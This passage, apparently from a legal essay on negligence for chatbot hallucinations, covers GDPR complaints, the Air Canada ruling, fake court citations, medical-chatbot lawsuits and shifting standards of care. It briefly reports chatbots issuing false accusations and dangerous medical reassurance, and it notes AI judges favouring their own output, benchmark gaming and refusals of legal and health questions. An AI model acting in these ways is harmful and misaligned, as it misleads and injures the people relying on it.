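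In a review of Volokh's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, Goldberg worries more about too little liability than too much. A person may learn that a chatbot generates an accusation against him but be unable to find out which friends or employers have seen it. He would struggle to prove that it harmed him.

### Complaints about false personal data

European data-protection law avoids part of that difficulty because a person can complain to a regulator without first proving a financial loss. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, which resembles a standard of reasonable care.

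In Holmen's complaint, noyb argues that OpenAI broke this rule and that, by warning that its output may be wrong, OpenAI in effect admits it cannot comply. The second argument goes too far, because a duty to take reasonable steps does not require a system that never errs. noyb is also vague about which step OpenAI left out. It asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer, fine-tune the model and pay a fine, but does not compare fine-tuning with a filter or a source check. It does say that Holmen had contacted OpenAI and received a template reply, which is a much more specific failure.

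The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models. noyb attributes the improvement to web search. If so, retrieval fixed the problem without retraining the model on the facts of Holmen's life.

Correcting a model is harder than correcting a database. In 2024 noyb complained about a public figure's wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but not correct the date. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which covers an unrelated case, partly explains why. A Dutch user asked what data OpenAI held about them, and OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would not find every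 mention that way. It also offered to filter the user's verified details out of future training. A company without such an index cannot simply look up a false fact and change it, so it has to control the output.

Regulators have not yet turned the accuracy rule into a standard companies could follow. Holmen's complaint went from Norway to Ireland and was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. The complaint about the date of birth also went to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending in late 2025, more than 18 months after filing. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI, has sections on subjects including transparency, legal basis and children, but none on accuracy.

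Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the ruling depended almost entirely on a procedural point, so it does not settle what accuracy requires.

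Lawyers also disagree about whether the rule covers hallucinations. Jansen and Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. The answer about Holmen seems to qualify, since it gave his full name and the length of a prison sentence, and read like a news summary.

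### What reasonable care requires before and after a complaint

**Blocking after notice** should count as reasonable care now. A specific complaint with convincing evidence makes the harm foreseeable, and blocking a repeat takes only an employee's time and an entry in a table. Suppose that investigating a complaint and adding the entry costs $200, and that repeating the accusation would have a 5% chance of costing the person a $10,000 job. The expected harm is $500, so a filter that prevents half of it avoids $250 in harm. That is more than the filter costs, so reasonable care requires it. OpenAI's agreement with Hood shows that a company could do something similar in April 2023.

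The company should block the claim rather than the person's name. Blocking the whole name is defensible for a few days while staff investigate, but a permanent block harms too many other people. A company that rents out its model should also apply the filter to the rented model or pass the notice to its deployers, so that the accusation does not keep appearing on their websites.

Caution in advance is harder to judge because the evidence is thin. HalluHard's experiment compared obscure artworks and papers with invented ones, but did not cover people. Ferrando and colleagues studied signals inside a model, not false accusations in a finished product. Neither estimates how many injuries a stricter rule for names would prevent, which a court would need to know.

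The formula does show how large that number would have to be. Suppose the procedure costs 5 cents for each draft that accuses someone, and in one of five such drafts it wrongly withholds a true statement worth $1 to a merely curious user. The total cost averages 25 cents per draft. If a false accusation that someone acts on does $10,000 of harm, the procedure pays for itself by preventing one such injury in every 40,000 drafts. A rate that high seems likely to me only for products that people use to make decisions about others, such as hiring, lending or renting.

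For those products, and for any chatbot that already searches the web, a deployer should at least require a source before the chatbot accuses a named person of a crime or serious misconduct, and should check that the source is about the same person. These systems already run the search, and checking the person's identity is a small addition to the check that a passage supports a sentence. The Munich publishers' case shows what can happen without this identity check. For a general chatbot without search, a court should ask for measurements before requiring the full procedure.

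A company could make those measurements itself. It could ask its chatbot about private people who have consented, people who share a name with someone notorious, and public figures with documented convictions, then count both the false accusations and the true statements withheld. If it found no false accusations in 3,000 independent questions, it could be 95% confident that the rate on similar questions was below about one in 1,000.

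A complaint also makes proof easier. The nurse may never learn that a landlord read about the wrong Edwin Tarrow. But if the nurse had already reported the error, the company's records could show when his notice arrived, when the filter took effect, and how many people received the accusation in between.

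## What to expect from developers, deployers and professional users

The nurse's notice helps only if it reaches a company that can act on it. The housing website can block the false conviction only in its own answers, while the developer can block it for every company that rents the model. None of the rulings described so far divides this work between companies. But the fourth of the five questions implies a division, because nobody is careless for omitting a safeguard they could not have used.

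| Party | What it controls | What it owes | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and effort settings | Abstention training, and tests of how often the model is wrong or declines | Results for each setting, known weak subjects, complaints about false claims |
| Deployer | Choice of model, documents, instructions, checks and permitted uses | Safeguards that suit the stakes, and a test on its own users' questions | Sources the user can open, and specific warnings |
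| Professional user | Whether to rely on the answer | Reading the source before relying on it | Reports of the errors they find |

The last column is there because each party depends on the one before it. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both trains and deploys ChatGPT, so it owes both sets of safeguards. A law firm that connects a rented model to its own files is a deployer as well as a user. Companies can also move the cost between them by contract. *AI in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, advises health-care organisations to negotiate promises from their vendors to cover losses from hallucinations. Such a promise settles who finally pays, but it doesn't limit what an injured patient can claim.

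### A model whose maker cannot see its uses

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer of such an open-weight model does not see users' questions or the model's answers. It cannot block a false accusation after a complaint or withdraw a faulty version from other people's computers.

The developer therefore doesn't owe those safeguards, but it trained the model and can be careless in how it trains, tests and describes it. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues measured average hallucination rates of 77% to 80% without search for models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, well above the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A worse score doesn't by itself make those developers negligent, but a deployer who chooses such a model for legal or medical questions starts with more errors, so a check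 that catches a given share of them prevents more harm.

When a developer releases a model's weights, control passes to whoever downloads them. The housing website could not retrain its rented model, but it could fine-tune an open one, attach a probe to it, or keep an exact copy so that an expert could repeat the tenant's question years later. Whether it has a duty to do any of this depends on what it can afford. Companies that run open models and rent out access can see the traffic, so they have the duty to block a claim once they are notified of it.

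The hardest disagreement is over uses that the maker can foresee but cannot observe. A maker that offers its model for medicine knows that people will ask it medical questions. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, tested ten open-source medical models released between 2022 and 2024, and the most accurate scored 0.65 on a factual-accuracy scale from 0 to 1. A maker should publish a result like that next to the download link. For a general model, it seems enough to publish error rates and name the high-stakes uses that the maker did not test. Requiring much more might stop companies from publishing weights at all, which would deprive small deployers of a cheap option and researchers of the chance to study the models' internals. A licence that forbids medical use should count for little as a safeguard unless somebody enforces it.

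### Air Canada's refund rule

The best-known ruling against a deployer concerns one incorrect chatbot statement about refunds. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel.

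Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

In February 2024 a small-claims body in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.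 He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares in his decision add up to ten dollars more than the total he used.)

In *Courts to Companies* (2026), the trade publication PYMNTS still treated the Air Canada case as the leading example, but the case is a weak precedent. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not name a precaution it should have taken. He had little evidence to consider because the airline did not tell him what kind of chatbot it was. Air Canada lost after offering no evidence about safeguards, whereas in Georgia Mark Walters lost partly because he had offered none himself.

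The obvious precaution was to compare the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to. The airline owned both texts, and they plainly contradicted each other. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee wrote the reply in advance, the equivalent precaution was to check it against the policy page.

### Invented cases in court filings

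Courts have dealt with careless professionals far more often than with careless deployers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases.

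The researcher Damien Charlotin tracks such rulings in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so fakes that nobody noticed are missing. The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

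Charlotin's case count is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. The latest figure will probably rise as he finds more rulings. The database is also a poor measure of how often lawyers cite real cases for points those cases don't support, because that is harder for a court to spot.

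Penalties have become heavier for lawyers who conceal fabricated citations. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. The federal court had already fined her $7,500. The Ohio court also suspended her for neglecting clients, including a couple who won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so the case does not show what penalty an otherwise careful lawyer would receive for four fake citations.

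Two other rulings illustrate the range of sanctions. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 in sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

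Courts require lawyers to check what they file, but don't require them to avoid AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one state changed its court rules to make filers verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". In addition to a lookup, Hicks recommends reading the case carefully to confirm that it supports the point, and using a citator (a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision) to confirm that it is still good law.

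### Whether the user's failure to check excuses the toolmaker

When a court sanctions a lawyer, it rules on her duty to the court, but not on the toolmaker's duty to her or the duties they both have to her client.

In *Carroll Towing*, the barge owner had to bear a third of its own loss from the sinking, although others had set the barge adrift. Most American states now divide losses by fault in a similar way. A lawyer who skipped her own check would therefore usually recover only part of her loss from a careless toolmaker, though in a few states her own carelessness would defeat a negligence claim entirely. Her carelessness should not reduce her client's claim, because the client did not choose the tool or write the brief.

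Toolmakers can reasonably argue that professionals differ from other users. A lawyer has the training and the duty to read a case, and after more than 2,000 published rulings she can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. She would also have less reason to check if the toolmaker covered all the losses.

But the toolmaker can foresee that some users won't check. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that filers caught with hallucinations had most often used chatbots, and many of those filers had no lawyer. The toolmaker can also run the lookup automatically for everyone, while each user would have to learn that it exists. Users' own checking belongs in the formula because it lowers the harm that the toolmaker's check would prevent. A tool therefore needs fewer checks if its users nearly always verify its output than if they rarely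 do.

The most important factor is who is better placed to know the truth. Air Canada was the authority on its own refund rule, so telling Moffatt to double-check was no defence. A lawyer can read a judgment as well as the tool's developer can, but a patient often has no way to tell whether a reassuring answer about a symptom is wrong.

### Medical chatbots

OpenAI's GPT Store offers versions of ChatGPT that other people have customized. In January 2026 Ogundoyin and colleagues found 6,233 of them aimed at health care. They tested 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. They asked each one a clinical question from MedQA, a medical benchmark, five times. Between 25% and 30% scored below 0.8 for factual accuracy.

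One question is a poor test of a medical product, and a score below 0.8 doesn't mean that an answer would injure anyone. The study is more useful for judging who could catch the bad products. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no correlation with popularity (−0.03) or with the number of reviews, and 91% of all 6,233 had no ratings. Patients therefore can't choose safely from the store page. The people who configured these products have some duty to test them as deployers, but one account had published 690, so it is unlikely to have tested each one carefully. OpenAI runs the store and already reviews what goes into it, so it could test any product presented as medical with a set of clinical questions. The Hangzhou court's higher standard for health-care services also supports such testing.

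The most important pending claim concerns ChatGPT. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. This account is his side, taken from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has made findings on it. Winters says he began asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about his health in 2024 and later uploaded his medical records. He says it diagnosed a nervous system disorder, advised him to rest in a recliner, and suggested that his dizzy spells would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. He says his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

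The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. The same article points out that OpenAI invites people to upload health records to ChatGPT Health, a later product. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports the allegation that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of safety.

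Unlike Walters in Georgia, Winters names precautions. He argues that a reasonable company would have tested the model comprehensively, displayed prominent medical warnings, and built in "hard stops" for conversations about medical care. He says that the actual warning was a small label stating that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and that its medical disclaimers became rarer as his conversations went on. The last allegation is his most useful if he can prove it, because keeping a disclaimer in place takes almost no effort. He would still have to show that he would have heeded the disclaimer.

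Blocking all medical conversations would fail the third question because it would withhold every useful answer along with the dangerous ones. A narrower rule could send users to a doctor when they describe warning signs, such as new groin pain after weeks of sitting still. A 2026 Oxford study described by ArentFox Schiff suggests another safeguard, having chatbots ask for missing details, which keeps most of their usefulness. In the study, chatbots identified the right condition 94% of the time when researchers gave them full details, but people who consulted chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, largely because they left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them.

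Winters also relies on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. He argues that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. If a court agreed, it would presume that OpenAI had been careless unless OpenAI rebutted the presumption, and the five questions would matter much less. One of the two statutes he cites took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism, so he will have trouble applying it to his case.

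### Three products and the five questions

The table applies the five questions to one safeguard in each of three products. The checking prices come from Fan and colleagues' searches and the rates Shi and colleagues listed for their reference checker.

| Question | General chatbot asked about a private person | Airline assistant asked about refunds | Legal research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Source and identity check on accusations | Comparison with the airline's policy page | Exact lookup of cited cases |
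| Has anyone measured it? | Not on private people | On harder texts, a similar check agreed with humans 86–88% of the time | Yes, several groups |
| What does it cost? | 0.6¢ for three accusations (assumed number) | 0.15¢ for three claims (assumed number) | No fee |
| What does it break? | Withholds a true statement in one draft in five (assumed) | Flags 5% of correct answers (assumed) | Flags 5% of real cases (assumed) |
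| Could the company use it? | Yes, if the product has search | Yes, it owns the page | Yes, since April 2024 |
| Do comparable firms? | Unknown | Unknown for airlines, though Anthropic sells part of it | Vendors sell such checkers to lawyers |

For the general chatbot, the check costs far less than the 5 cents assumed earlier for the identity procedure, but this hardly changes the result because nearly all of the cost comes from withholding true statements. With the other assumptions unchanged, the check has to prevent one injury in about 48,500 accusing drafts instead of one in 40,000. If better identity matching reduced wrongly withheld statements to an assumed one draft in 20, preventing one injury in about 178,000 would be enough. The company should therefore work on telling namesakes apart rather than on finding a cheaper search.

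In the airline case, Moffatt's damages were worth about US$480 (at an assumed exchange rate of 0.74). If every flagged answer goes to a human agent at $5 a time (assumed), false alarms cost 25 cents per answer, so checking answers against the policy page has to prevent one such loss in about 1,900 answers to justify its cost. The assistant could instead show the customer the policy page's wording. If the inconvenience to the customer is valued at 10 cents (assumed), preventing one loss in about 74,000 answers is enough. Only answers about fares, refunds and similar rules need the check.

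Suppose a legal tool writes memos that each cite 12 cases, and it gets cases wrong 6.57% of the time, as GPT-5.1 did in Liu and colleagues' tests. If the errors are independent, 56% of memos contain at least one bad citation. A lookup that catches 95% of bad citations, if one can be built, would reduce that to 4%. If each false alarm takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, false alarms cost about $5.60 per memo. The lookup is then worth having if even one in about 700 of the memos it corrects would otherwise have led to a fine like the Cleveland lawyer's $7,500 federal one. The real cost is lower, because the lawyer should open every case anyway.

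A lookup is not enough for a legal research tool, because it misses errors about what the sources say. In a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Comparing a memo with its sources adds only about a cent to its cost, so reasonable care requires that too. Errors in a medical tool could cause much greater loss, which justifies an open search on claims about doses or urgent symptoms.

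| Product | Owed | Optional | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Blocking a false claim after credible notice; a matching source for accusations if the product has search; tests on consenting private people | The full identity procedure in a product without search, until tests show a need | Dated complaints and filter entries; test results; the source behind each accusation |
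| Airline assistant | Answers from current policy pages; comparison before display; prompt correction after a complaint | Open web search; a second model as checker | Dated copies of each page; the text the model read; the checker's result |
| Legal or medical research tool | Lookup of sources; comparison with their text; a note on anything unconfirmed; for medicine, questions about missing details and open search on dangerous claims | For law, open search on every claim | The result for each citation; the passage compared; error rates on a reviewed sample |

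These records describe people's legal and medical problems, so a company should limit access to them and delete them once the time for bringing a claim has passed. Until then it has good reason to keep them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and Air Canada produced no evidence of how it had tried to keep that reply accurate.

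## How the standard should change as methods improve

The duties listed for the three products depend on measurements of particular models, which developers keep replacing. A safeguard that cost too much when a company launched its chatbot may become cheap a year later, and one it already pays for may stop catching hallucinations. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to remove duties as well as add them.

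### How quickly the evidence ages

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and 2026. At publication, the newest model each one tested had been out for a median of 474 days. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. The median model age was 218 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 504.5 days for journal articles. Faster peer review would help only a little, because about four fifths of the articles that came out after a successor had also been submitted after it.

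A newer model may be no better at the task a study tested, so an old result may still hold. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and calculated how much of the original effect remained. Twenty-two findings had expired, meaning a fifth or less of the effect was left. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

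The finding that language models often invent references is among those now out of date. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the references in literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. When a later study used the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other recent models still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a blog post about the later study, concludes that the best models' rate is at or near zero. The findings that models invent software packages and hallucinate about niche subjects had weakened but were not out of date.

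A finding can "expire" while the problem it describes is still serious. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so this finding could expire while about one reference in nine was still fake, and a chatbot with that error rate would plainly need a lookup. Only the near-zero results raise doubt about whether a lookup is needed, and they come from particular models and fairly ordinary prompts.

The findings also expired at very different speeds. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More") reports that those that expired lasted about 16 months on average, and one lasted six weeks. About 60% of the flaws were still noticeable after two years, so no single expiry date would suit all the findings.

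Two other studies are reasons not to drop safeguards too early. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. The best model's test results can differ greatly from what people publish with the models they actually use. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment in which a model wrote diary-like entries about a real person's life. Given the same inputs, two models from 2026 produced entries that failed a fact check on all 60 sampled days, as the originals had. The inputs apparently contained little about what had happened each day, and a better model cannot recover facts it never received. Retrieval is therefore likely to remain necessary for longer than a check for invented sources.

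### When a duty should lapse

In the housing website's figures, an exact lookup cost 1 cent per answer and prevented 9 cents of harm. If invented sources become rarer and nothing else changes, the lookup prevents proportionally less harm. It breaks even when they are nine times rarer, and after that reasonable care no longer requires it. If the average loss were $30,000 instead of $300, the lookup would prevent $9 of harm per answer and stay worthwhile until invented sources were 900 times rarer. The duty to run the lookup should therefore lapse much sooner for questions about rent deposits than for those about drug doses, where errors can cause larger losses.

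A company that wants to drop the lookup should test its own model with the lookup switched off. Otherwise a low error rate might only show that the lookup is working. Suppose 4.5% of the website's citations were originally invented, which puts the break-even rate at 0.5%. If a tester checks 600 independent citations from the new model and finds that none are invented, the website can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

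Other duties should grow at the same time. In Queen and Zou's tests, one of the three findings that became stronger is that models used as judges favour their own output. A company that uses one model both to write answers and to check them now has more reason to change the checker, or to give it evidence not written by a model. The website might reasonably drop its lookup and have to replace its checker in the same year.

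### Four ways to set a moving standard

Suppose ten companies, including the housing website, offer chatbots about rental law. Seven of the chatbots answer from the local code without checking the result. Two also compare each answer with the code, and one makes that comparison and runs an open search on every claim. In the earlier figures, the comparison prevented 10 cents of harm and cost 2 cents, while the open search prevented 2 cents of harm and cost 4 cents. The table shows what each of four standards would require of the website. The list of companies and the threshold are invented.

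| Standard | What the website would owe |
|---|---|
| Industry average | Answers from the code, with no check |
| Best available practice | Comparison and open search |
| Fixed written list from 2023 | A warning and a check for invented sources |
| Threshold on a benchmark | At most 5% unsupported claims, by any method |

The industry average, which the Hangzhou court used, requires too little here because it leaves out the comparison. It also gives companies a reason to wait, since each company that adopts a safeguard brings the average closer to requiring it of the others. A company can meet the standard in name only, such as by adding a search tool whose results the model never opens. The standard also becomes outdated when most companies fail to keep up with better methods.

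**Best available practice** has the opposite fault, because it would oblige the website to buy an open search that costs twice what it saves. A large company could exploit this rule by adopting an expensive safeguard that smaller rivals can't afford. It could also keep a cheap and effective method secret so that nobody could require it to use that method on another product. The rule rarely lags behind new methods, but the best performer can change within weeks, and a deployer can't rebuild its product every time.

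A fixed list of safeguards has the great advantage that a small company knows what to build. But a company can install everything on the list and have none of it work, as with the broken radios on the tugs. A list also reflects the concerns of the year it was written. In 2023, when more than half of ChatGPT's references could be fake, a sensible committee would have focused on invented sources and might have overlooked real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for.

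A performance threshold lets a company choose its method, which is attractive when methods change quickly. However, a company can pass by training on the test questions or by declining to answer most of them. A respected test can also become unreliable quickly. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, in August 2024 and retired it 18 months later. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) treats this as the most visible case of a wider problem, which includes test material leaking into training data and errors in the answer keys.

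AA-Omniscience seems to have avoided the first of these faults. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions, the average net score was only 0.2 points lower on the public ones. Models trained on the public questions should have scored higher on them. But many questions had become too easy, so the firm removed them in October 2026. Most models' scores then fell, although the models had not changed.

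A legal threshold for error rates is meaningless unless it specifies the version of the test, and someone has to recalculate it whenever the test changes. Suppose a company passes a 1,000-question test if its model gets at most 10% wrong. The model gets 90 wrong, or 9%, and passes. If the tester then removes 500 questions that every model answers correctly, the same model gets 90 of 500 wrong, or 18%, and fails.

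Before relying on any score, a court could ask for the audit trail that Ganhotra proposes, which includes checks for leaked questions and a second score on a cleaned-up subset. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that test-makers use a representative set of tasks, prepare for contamination and analyse the errors.

These standards work better together. The cost formula should determine which safeguards are worth requiring, and a written list with expiry dates can set out which ones currently qualify. A test on the company's own answers then shows whether the safeguards work.

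### How new precautions affect negligence

Law professor Mark Grady's *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988) argues that better safeguards can increase the number of negligent acts even as they reduce the number of injuries. Some precautions last once taken, such as installing a radio, but others must be repeated, such as listening to the radio for the forecast, and people sometimes forget. New technology creates more precautions that must be repeated, and courts seldom excuse a lapse on the grounds that the defendant is usually careful.

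Suppose a legal chatbot invents 1,000 cases in every million answers, and no practical check exists, so none of these errors is negligent. Then a database lookup becomes available and catches 950 of them. Of the 50 that remain, 10 reach users because the database failed to respond and the system sent the answer anyway. Errors have fallen by 95%, but the number that look negligent has risen from none to 10.

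More negligence claims would therefore not show that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. Unlike Grady's forgetful people, a chatbot can also be programmed to hold back an answer, or mark it as unchecked, whenever the lookup fails. A court should ask whether the company planned for such failures. If it did, a rare breakdown is weak evidence of carelessness.

Cautious companies can also raise the standard for everyone else. Gibson (2008) calls this process "doctrinal feedback" in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*. Doctors who are unsure what the law requires do more than it requires. Courts then look to what doctors do, so the extra care becomes the new minimum, and cautious doctors have to do even more to avoid liability. Gibson argues that this has led the law to require an unreasonable level of medical care.

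In the rental example, large companies might all add the open search to protect themselves. A court that followed custom would then require the website to add it too, even though it costs more than it saves. But custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so the website could still win by showing that the search costs more than it saves. Competition also discourages companies from making their products slower and more expensive than the law requires.

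Competition discourages unnecessary refusals less than it discourages unnecessary searches. An extra search costs the company money, while a refusal mostly hurts the user who needed the answer. If chatbot companies do more than the standard requires, they may do it by declining more questions about law and health, so a high refusal rate should not by itself count as evidence of care.

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, object that relying on custom penalises innovators and favours companies that copy conventional technology. Bexis (2008), on the Drug and Device Law blog, summarises the complaint as being about looking backwards. Suppose one company uses the customary check, and 100 tenants lose $300 each. A rival replaces that check with a better one of its own, and only 40 tenants lose $300 each. A court that equates custom with reasonable care would clear the first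 company and could make the second pay $12,000 for omitting the customary check.

Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* already rejects the view that following custom is enough to show reasonable care. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, notes that this opinion is one of the two main influences on the economic analysis of negligence, and that the two disagree about custom. Hemel also argues that lawsuits produce information about how to avoid accidents, which benefits people outside the case. If a court looks only at custom, much of this benefit is lost, because nobody has to measure whether the customary safeguard works.

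Innovators also have other legal advantages, since American law generally encourages risky innovation, such as by limiting shareholders' liability for a company's debts (Henderson, 2016, *Torts v. Technology*). A modest further protection would be enough to address Parchomovsky and Stein's complaint. A company should be free to replace a customary safeguard if it first tested the replacement and found that it prevented at least as much harm.

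### Whether care is judged at release or at each answer

Suppose the housing website launches its chatbot in January, a cheap comparison tool appears in June, and the tenant asks her question in December. A court would find the website careful if it judged by what was possible in January, but might not if it judged by what was possible in December, because the website had six months to add the tool.

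The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with this problem for defective products. It imposes strict liability, defines software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU*, a news item about the directive, notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

The tenant could not use the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover her wasted filing fee or the damage a false accusation does to someone's reputation. A patient whose blood clots went untreated after bad advice would have a better chance of claiming under it.

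Even the patient faces a difficulty, because the directive's introductory text excludes information itself from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it had printed harmful health advice. The patient would have to argue that the defect was in the software, such as a missing check, rather than in the sentence it displayed. No court has yet decided whether that argument works for chatbots under the new directive.

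The directive is much clearer on timing. A court considers the safety that people were entitled to expect when the product was placed on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when that control ended. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs its chatbot on its own computers therefore remains responsible up to the moment of the answer. It can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release if its own software, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, caused the defect. But a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so a rival's lower error rate would not be enough by itself to show a defect.

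The directive also contains a state-of-the-art defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, at release or while it controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can keep existing laws that deny this defence. The defence is unlikely to help much with hallucinations, because it depends on whether the defect was discoverable rather than on whether a remedy was affordable. A company that warns every user that its chatbot invents things would struggle to prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

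Negligence law should treat time the same way, because a hosted chatbot can change long after its release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A test from launch day may therefore not describe the system that answered the tenant.

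A deployer can limit this problem by choosing a fixed version. *Version Drift*, an essay on evaluating models, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic offer identifiers tied to a particular release. Fixing the version keeps the deployer's tests useful, but the deployer's duties can still change. The website could still add a comparison in June, because that software runs outside the model.

The directive is harder to apply to open-weight models because their makers can publish a corrected version but can't install it on other people's computers. Courts may have to decide whether publishing a correction counts as being able to supply updates. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which will protect hobbyists but probably not a company that publishes a model to attract customers.

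Companies need time to test and install a new safeguard, so it would be unfair to judge each answer by what was possible on the day it was given without allowing for that delay.

### What written standards require of false output

Existing written standards give little guidance on either the timing or the level of care. The 2024 Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls hallucinations "confabulation" and suggests that companies verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during later monitoring. These suggestions closely match two of the checks discussed earlier, but the profile is voluntary and sets no error rate.

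AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, calls for companies to adopt safeguards against hallucinated output and have outside experts test for it. A certificate is useful evidence that someone did the testing, but a court would still need to see which questions the testers asked and what they found.

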